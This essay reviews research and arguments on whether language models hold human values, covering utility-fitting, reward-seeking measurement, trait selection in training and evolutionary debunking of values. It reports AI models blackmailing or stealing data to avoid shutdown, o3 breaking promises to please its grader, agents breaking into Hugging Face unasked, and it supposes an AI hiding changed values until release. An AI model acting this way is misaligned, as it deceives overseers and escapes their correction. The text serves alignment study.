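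Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, doesn't apply to language models. No mind can search every possible plan, so it has to ignore nearly all its options, and he thinks it uses its values to choose which ones. A language model considers only plausible next steps, and human ideas of what is good help determine what is plausible. If asked to design a paperclip factory, it would never propose using people as raw material. An AI also couldn't set out to remove every obstacle to its goal, because the list of possible obstacles, from rust to nesting birds, is endless.

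Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Natural selection would act on them too, and they might evolve values that bring them into competition with us, for example over electricity.

### What reinforcement does to the argument

Self-maintenance may well explain how animals came to have values, but that doesn't mean that only self-maintaining things can pursue goals. The small network that looked for cheese in mazes did so without having to maintain itself. Heylighen would say that it had an acquired preference, not an inherent value. That distinction matters for whether an AI can suffer, but much less for whether it could harm people who get in the way of its goals.

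His account of vicarious selectors also applies to AI more directly than he suggests. He describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection. Our sense of taste stands in for what killed our ancestors. By the same reasoning, a model's learned tendencies stand in for whatever gave it a high score. When a program does the scoring, for example by checking whether the model's code passes some tests, scoring well isn't quite the same as being useful.

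The claim that models have no drive to survive is hard to reconcile with the claim that they absorb human values, because people who write about death mostly don't want to die. Chloe Li and colleagues tested models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that someone is about to shut it down and could use blackmail or data theft to prevent this. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* (2026), Qwen3-32B misbehaved 54% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 68%, and their reasoning often cited self-preservation. Although the scenarios were invented, they show that a model can act to save itself without a metabolism. The rates fell to 7% and 5% when the team first trained the models on documents explaining the values they were supposed to have.

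Human writing also contains villains. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) explains that a model that has only learned to predict text has no personality of its own and imitates the author of whatever it is given. Given the first pages of a terrorist's manifesto, such a model may complete Heylighen's sentence with a justification. Developers then train the model to play one character, usually a friendly assistant, but it can fall out of character. In February 2024, a leading question was enough to make Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and threaten users who wouldn't worship it. So a model learns many sets of values from text, and later training has to select among them.

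That selection can go wrong unexpectedly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, after which it gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, found this hopeful because it suggested that a few good habits might also generalise and make a model good overall.

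Heylighen's argument about orthogonality shows that an intelligent agent needs something to guide its search, but not that the guide has to be human morality. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned which chess moves deserve attention by playing against itself, without training on any text. Searching every plan is impossible, but this rules out only an exact maximiser, which Taylor never assumed. Reinforcement can also make an AI system favour a step that ordinary human writing would make unlikely. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no user had asked them to.

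### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that, for one kind of question, a language model's values can be reduced at least roughly to one utility function, although Heylighen says they can't be. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

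They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next in a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers X to Y is

P = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a bicycle a mean of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76% of the time. The team looked for the means and variances that best fitted the answers, and checked how well they predicted the model's other choices.

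The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and fewer of their preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model answered at random, 25% of its comparisons among three outcomes would be circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

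Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their values changed. They also resembled each other more, and most had similar political views. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same text. If so, the similarity is not evidence that intelligence itself leads different minds to the same values.

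The method can't distinguish an indifferent model from one that always answers "A", because both score 50% on every pair once the researchers pool both orders. Some of the apparent growth in firm preferences could therefore come from larger models being less affected by the order of the options. Forcing a choice can also create a preference. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that models' answers to questions about values varied greatly with the format of the question. When they re-examined GPT-4o's valuation of lives, they found that the result depended on denying the model a neutral answer.

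The exchange rates can also make a weak preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × ln N + b, where a and b can differ between countries. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries, b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and all the variances are 1. The model then picks one Japanese life over one American life only Φ(0.46/√2) ≈ 63% of the time. But ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 is also 0.46. The model's main fault in this example is that its utility rises very little with the number of lives saved.

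Heylighen and Mazeika et al. may both be right, because a single utility function can summarise a model's answers to one type of question even if the same model behaves quite differently when it writes code or role-plays a villain.

### Knowing what people value

A model can predict what people value without valuing it. Without claiming that GPT-4 was good, Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that it should still make Yudkowsky and his colleagues less worried, because anyone could now describe an outcome to a program and get a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Writing down what people want had seemed very hard, and developers now had something they could use as a target for a more powerful AI.

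His critics answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Experience corrects false beliefs, because an AI that misunderstands economics, for example, will make bad forecasts. But an AI that understands economics can forecast equally well whether or not it cares about people.

Developers can correct bad behaviour, though. If half of a model's training consists of situations in which it loses points for treating people badly, it is penalised as much for indifference as for ignorance. The critics replied that an AI that pleases its developers only to protect some other goal gets the same points as one that cares. They added that learning half of the skills an AI needs helps it to learn the rest, whereas learning half of human values does not push it to learn the other half. This second point is less convincing,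 since developers can make training more detailed as a model improves. Once a model has learned never to lie, for example, they can start to penalise it for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding.

Barnett seems right that describing human values is no longer the main obstacle in everyday cases. But researchers can't tell from a good score why a model behaves well if the scoring always matches what its developers want. To find out, they have to make the model believe that the two differ.

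### Pleasing the grader or the developer

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader (whatever scores its work) rewards.

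They couldn't simply tell a model what the grader wanted, because it might disbelieve them or recognise a test. So they trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that took the claim for granted. In one copy of the model's world, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. If G is the grader, D the rival authority and f a feature of the code, the measure is

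rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't.

The trials need a rival authority because, in earlier trials that mentioned only one authority, models reasoned that others probably liked whatever it liked. A model that switched style in those earlier trials might therefore have been trying to please its users.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. One copy of the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

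| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. The late version was following the grader rather than simply becoming dishonest. It usually kept its word when it thought that the grader rewarded honesty but the company's leaders wanted the task finished.

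During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader on questions of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. To check the method, the team trained three models, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. The gap in the grader's favour was also larger for a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, at 86 percentage points compared with 33 for the original model.

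These results have several limitations. The o3 versions are not the product OpenAI released, and all the tasks resemble those on which labs use reinforcement most heavily. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, notes that both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they brought honesty to mind. Some unnoticed difference between the documents could also have favoured one authority. The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after automatically graded training, and did not find it. That was a course project on one model, but it counts against the idea that any amount of such training produces reward-seeking.

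### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Nobody at OpenAI meant to reward thinking about the grader, but training could still make it more common. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and thinks about the grader in four of them. Three of those four succeed, and so do three of the other six. If training copied only the six successful attempts, the share in which the model thinks about the grader would rise from 40% to 50%.

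The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised for natural selection, describes this in general:

change in the average trait = cov(w, z) / w̄ + transmission.

Here z is the trait, w is success, w̄ is average success, and cov(w, z) measures how much the trait and success vary together. In the example, the first term is 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1, the ten-point rise. The transmission term covers changes in the trait during copying. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to patterns of activity inside a model learning to solve school maths problems. The researchers held the detection of these patterns fixed, so that only selection could change how common they were. The equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 training steps. How strongly a pattern was associated with reward at the start tended to predict whether it would spread, but not exactly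 how far.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of punishing its symptoms. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy mathematical model.

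Training on many kinds of task can favour general habits over specialised ones. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A habit that suits this task can be reinforced in all of them. If the attempts are instead spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each specialised habit can be reinforced in only ten, but trying to work out what the grader wants can still help in all 10,000. So can sincerely trying to work out what the user wants, as long as the graders reward it. Researchers can use the framework to measure whether a trait is spreading, but only if they have thought of the trait and found a way to detect it. The framework also doesn't show how a model with that trait will behave when no reward is available.

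Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic examined that question in August 2026, in work that Astral Codex Ten describes. They trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. It learned to cheat enthusiastically, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. Unlike Evans's model, which had become bad in general, this one seemed to have learned that graded tasks have their own rules.

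Good traits can spread as well. OpenAI researchers mixed into a model's training a small share of conversations that rewarded honesty, fairness and concern for people. According to The Decoder's report on this "beneficial trait" training, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests on subjects the conversations had not covered. What a model learns also depends on its earlier training. Li's team trained two copies of a model to express identical tastes in cheese. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these tastes by patriotism, and the other on documents that explained them by thrift. The patriotic copy then favoured pro-American policies, and the thrifty one preferred affordable art.

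### From a single task to a long-term plan

Taylor's argument concerns highly capable agents with long-term goals, and a model pursuing a high score on its current task isn't obviously one. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher recalls that many people found o3's reasoning less worrying for this reason. A model whose goal ends with the task has no motive to scheme about what happens afterwards. But this is less reassuring as tasks get longer. If the task is to run a company for a year, a model pursuing a good score at the end has a year to hide its losses and a reason to stop anyone from replacing it before the year ends.

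The score might also be a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants to avoid modification until it can pursue another goal. The two would give the same results in every experiment above, and would behave differently only when the grader no longer had any power over them. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* offers a more modest explanation. He doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could. He thinks it wants to solve the task in certain kinds of coding problem, and that this probably doesn't extend much further. He still expects that smarter models with such a habit could be dangerous for similar reasons.

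Mazeika's results are even less relevant to Taylor's measure, which depends on the world that an AI would rank highest out of all those it could create. We learn very little about that from a preference for parrots over bicycles. Training on human writing makes it much less likely that an AI will start out with values foreign to ours, which weakens Taylor's claim that an AI nobody had aligned would be further from us than aliens are. But very little of that writing is about choices on such a scale, and developers can't have a model make such choices repeatedly and grade the results.

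## Does an evolutionary origin make human values a better or a worse target?

Natural selection shaped much of what people want, at least in outline, and writers on alignment have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some hope that evolutionary theory can help an AI work out what humans value. Others point out that our values may have spread only because they helped our ancestors have children, which is no reason to think they are right, and that a clever AI might notice this.

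### Letting biologists define human values

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley imagines an AI that already wants to learn human values and asks us what "human values" means. One answer is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a forecast of what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley thinks this is too loose, because nobody knows whether the forecast would settle on a single result. His own answer has four steps.

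1. Evolutionary psychology explains animal behaviour, including ours, by natural selection. It can predict what people want, why they want it, and when their wants will lead them astray.
2. An AI is a tool. Richard Dawkins counted a beaver's dam as part of the beaver's "extended phenotype", because selection among beavers improves the dam for the beavers' benefit. The dam has no interests of its own, and we should build AI that has none either.
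3. The AI should serve everyone. Humans live in groups that include non-relatives, and they evolved a sense of fairness on which every member counts. In a global economy, the group is the whole species.
4. Human values are the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. Some of these concern what a person wants for herself, such as all the money in the bank. Others are compromises that let a group function, such as leaving the bank's money alone.

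Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible but untested stories. He offers a starting point for the AI's research, not a finished list of values.

The definition can cover some values that vary with upbringing. Suppose researchers found that people who grow up in dangerous times consistently care more about social cohesion and less about individual freedom. That tendency might itself be an adaptation, and human values would then include a conditional preference for giving cohesion more weight if your society was in danger when you were young.

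Dearnaley expects an evolutionary account of human values to produce only a partial ordering of outcomes, not a utility function. People share a clear intuition that killing everyone is wrong, but their shared intuitions don't settle how much freedom to give up for cohesion, and they barely apply to the moons of Jupiter. For example, scores of 10 for a free society, 6 for a cohesive one and 0 for extinction fit the ordering. They still fit if we swap the 10 and the 6, but not if extinction gets the 10. He counts an AI as aligned if its utility function fits the ordering, so someone still has to choose among the functions that fit.

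That choice could matter a great deal. Opposition to slavery is probably not an adaptation, so the definition allows societies to differ on slavery unless our evolved sense of fairness rules it out.

Evolved wants can also harm us in a world they didn't evolve for. People love sugar and fat, which were scarce for our ancestors, and now die of heart disease. Dearnaley says that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle whether an AI should let them eat what they like. For such cases he proposes a smaller version of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the AI would discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and had adapted further to our surroundings. He argues that overriding a harmful instinct after reflection is an adaptation too. When a commenter said that this continued Yudkowsky's proposal rather than replacing it, Dearnaley largely agreed. The smaller version may be needed in most cases,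 since nearly every choice a powerful AI could offer us would be new to our species.

### Tribalism, ambition and other adaptations

One commenter objected that evolved fairness applies to "my tribe". Concern for all of humanity developed late and is unusual, so an AI that inferred our values from our evolutionary history would probably learn to favour some groups over others. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, intelligent people have good reason to treat the species as their tribe. That may be so, but his reply is about what would be wise today, whereas his definition is about what evolved. The commenter added that technologically advanced groups are fighting one another now.

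The same commenter argued that copying human values into an AI wouldn't make it safe, because they include self-preservation, ambition and the wish to dominate. He would rather select AIs for helpfulness, as breeders select animals, without using human values. Dearnaley answered that an aligned AI wouldn't copy our wish to survive, but would want humans to survive and claim no such right for itself. This deals with self-preservation but not ambition. An AI that faithfully served a man who wanted to rule his neighbours would help him do it, unless it gave more weight to their wish to be left alone.

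Others disputed the second step. Dearnaley thinks it would be a mistake to give moral weight to an AI that we could have built not to want it. Our moral feelings evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have their own interests whether we like it or not. A commenter answered that the suffering of any sentient being matters to him, regardless of what evolution favours. His concern is also a human value, so an AI that served human values would have to take it into account.

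### How an origin can undermine a belief

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, draw a different lesson from a similar attitude. Suppose people disregard the interests of digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were available to our ancestors. This would explain the attitude without giving us any reason to think it correct, so we might have to abandon it. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

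Dale and Saad illustrate it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you have no good reason to hold the belief until you check.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, discusses people's tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A debunking argument against it goes like this:

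1. People tend to feel that they have less reason to help someone if he is an outsider.
2. Natural selection explains the feeling. Our ancestors left more descendants if they helped insiders, who were more likely to be relatives or to return the favour.
3. The explanation works equally well whether or not outsiders really matter less.
4. So the feeling is no evidence that they matter less.
5. Unless we have other evidence, we shouldn't believe that they do.

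Most readers will gladly give up this belief, but the same argument also seems to undermine the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and perhaps most of what we value.

Street aims the wider argument at moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone feels. She accepts that culture and reflection also shape our judgements, but thinks both start from tendencies that natural selection gave us. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. So realists have to explain how natural selection relates to moral truth.

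If moral realists see no relation between the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values and the moral truth, they must accept that our values would match that truth only by an extraordinary coincidence.

If realists do see a relation, they have to claim that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Noticing a fire keeps an animal from getting burnt, but it is hard to see how noticing a moral truth would help it survive. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived. This works whether or not the feeling was correct. The same kind of explanation also covers our bias against outsiders, which realists can hardly attribute to moral insight.

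Street rejects realism rather than concluding that our values are worthless. She holds that what is valuable depends on what creatures value. On one version of this view, a value judgement is true for a person if they would still hold it after testing all their value judgements against one another. Evolution supplied the values they start from, and there is no independent truth that those values could fail to match. The person can still be wrong by their own standards, for example if their dislike of outsiders wouldn't survive the test.

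### An AI that reads philosophy

Even an unsound debunking argument could cause trouble, because an AI could change its values after reading it. Suppose developers train an AI to help hospitals save lives, without exposing it to such arguments. Once in use, it reads about why natural selection made people fear an early death and concludes that an early death isn't bad, so its values now differ from those it had when the developers tested it.

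Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep such arguments from a capable AI. The premises are scattered through a great many texts, and an AI that noticed a gap might infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since it could lose almost any value. So developers might teach it to accept some and reject others, but this could go wrong in several ways:

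- An AI that has learned to reject prejudice against other species as a kind of tribalism might also reject special concern for friends and family.
- If developers would refuse to release an AI with its new values, it has a reason to hide them until after its release.
- It might seek out arguments that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.
- It might debunk its own training, because its values came from people who often influence others for reasons unrelated to the truth, and whose own values came from natural selection.

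The usual training methods don't solve the problem by themselves.

| Method | How the AI learns | Difficulty with debunking arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | It copies what people do | Experts disagree about the right response, so developers have no agreed example for it to copy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | It infers people's values from their behaviour | It may infer the right values and abandon them when it meets an argument |
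| Human feedback | People compare its actions and choose the better one | Most people have no training in judging such arguments |
| Iterated amplification | Copies of a model each solve part of a problem, and their combined work trains a stronger model | The arguments mix ethics, biology and the theory of knowledge, and nobody knows how to divide them up |

A different target wouldn't avoid the problem either. If developers aim for what is morally right, they have to decide which moral beliefs survive debunking. If they aim for what people want, many people want their views to reflect the best evidence, including evidence about where those views came from. If they let people vote, they have to decide whether to count votes that rest on discredited prejudices.

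Dale and Saad recommend that an AI should err towards changing its values too little rather than too much. Mishandling one of these arguments could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas even good handling won't fix an AI that is already dangerous. They suggest training an AI to ask a human before it takes any high-stakes action, and letting people correct it later.

They also propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. The copies read invented evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against is enough to block the killing.

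If each of the parliament's three members had an independent 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, all three would fall for it only 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model probably share weaknesses. If 5% of bad arguments fool all three for the same reason, the parliament fails at least fifty times as often. Dale and Saad accept that the parliament also suits only decisions where waiting is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway.

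The danger is a conjecture, and they call for experiments. People who find Street's argument convincing seem to go on loving their children, so accepting it needn't change what someone wants. The argument is most likely to change an AI whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is right, and less likely to change one whose only goal is to calculate π, since that goal doesn't depend on any moral belief.

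### Can evolved values be right?

Some realists defend the claim, which Street calls bad science, that natural selection led us towards moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim fail and that it may be true.

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that realists can explain how evolution could have given us true value judgements without assuming that we evolved to detect moral truths. Suppose pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Natural selection made us enjoy food, sex, company and our children's welfare, because people who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more descendants. We came to value these things because we enjoy them, and if pleasure is usually good, that enjoyment also makes them good for us, so our judgements are true. If pleasure isn't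 usually good and pain isn't usually bad, most of our value judgements are wrong, but Skarsaune thinks a realist can accept that.

The argument depends on its assumption about pleasure and pain, which natural selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. Street adds that a sensation counts as pain partly because we are inclined to want it to stop, so its badness depends on our attitudes. Skarsaune replies that leading realists never denied this and claim only that pain would be bad whatever we believed about it.

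If he is right, debunking weakens the case for some values much more than others. The wish to avoid pain is fairly safe. Favouring one's own group lacks the same support, and he notes that most people he knows reject such favouritism on reflection.

Their rejection suggests that we can correct evolved biases by thinking about them. Street objects that we have no independent standard for doing so. When we reflect on a value, we test it against our other values, and if evolution has distorted all of them, the test is unreliable.

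This objection is strong against relying on reflection to justify all our values at once, but much weaker against correcting them one at a time. Someone can give up her bias against foreigners because it conflicts with her belief that suffering matters equally wherever it happens. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not this kind of impartial concern, which natural selection doesn't easily explain. But a belief isn't true just because natural selection can't explain it. She may have learned it from her teachers, and Street thinks any good scientific explanation of our values, cultural or biological, raises the same problem for realists.

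### Alignment and moral correctness

Taylor's definition avoids most of this argument because it concerns wants, and a want doesn't have to be true. Alice is hungry because hungry ancestors survived, but learning this wouldn't show that she was wrong to want lunch. Dale and Saad similarly argue that explaining the history of etiquette can't debunk it, because what counts as good manners depends on our attitudes.

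Debunking arguments can still matter, because some people want to do what is really right and not just what they happen to approve of. Someone like that would want an AI to tell her if her moral beliefs came from an unreliable source, so these arguments would help the AI give her what she wants.

An AI could be aligned and still do wrong. Taylor explores this possibility in a short story, *Moral Reality Check*, in which a researcher at an AI company starts from the idea that humans reason imperfectly. She also suggests that an AI might learn general moral principles because they help it solve many kinds of problem, and then apply them to the real world.

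Suppose there are moral truths, and that they give full weight to the suffering of animals and the happiness of digital minds. Four possible worlds might then score as follows.

| World | By what people want | By moral truth |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish and keep farming animals cruelly | 10 | 4 |
| People are slightly poorer and treat animals well | 8 | 10 |
| Happy digital minds have replaced people | 0 | 7 |
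| Computers calculate π and nobody is conscious | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly aligned AI would choose the first world. An AI that chose the second would be less aligned but do more good. An AI that chose the third would get the lowest possible alignment score but still produce a morally better outcome than the aligned AI. So if the two standards diverge, a low alignment score shows that people would hate the outcome, but not that it is morally bad.

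Anyone who thinks that killing people is wrong whatever the benefits would score the third world far lower than 7. Even if 7 is right, few of us would agree to die for that world, and by our own values we would have good reason to stop the AI.

The possibility of divergence is also no reason to expect good results from an unaligned AI. Taylor notes that if morality consists of duties, such an AI would probably respect them less than one aligned with them. To build a moral AI, developers would first have to find out what morality requires, then solve much the same technical problem as they would to build an obedient one.

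If Street is right, no moral truth is independent of everyone's values. The first world could still be a mistake for us, but only if we would reject cruel farming after testing our values against one another. An AI that filled the Earth with computers calculating π might pass the same test by its own values. If it did, it would have made no moral error that we could point out to it, even though we would have lost everything we care about.
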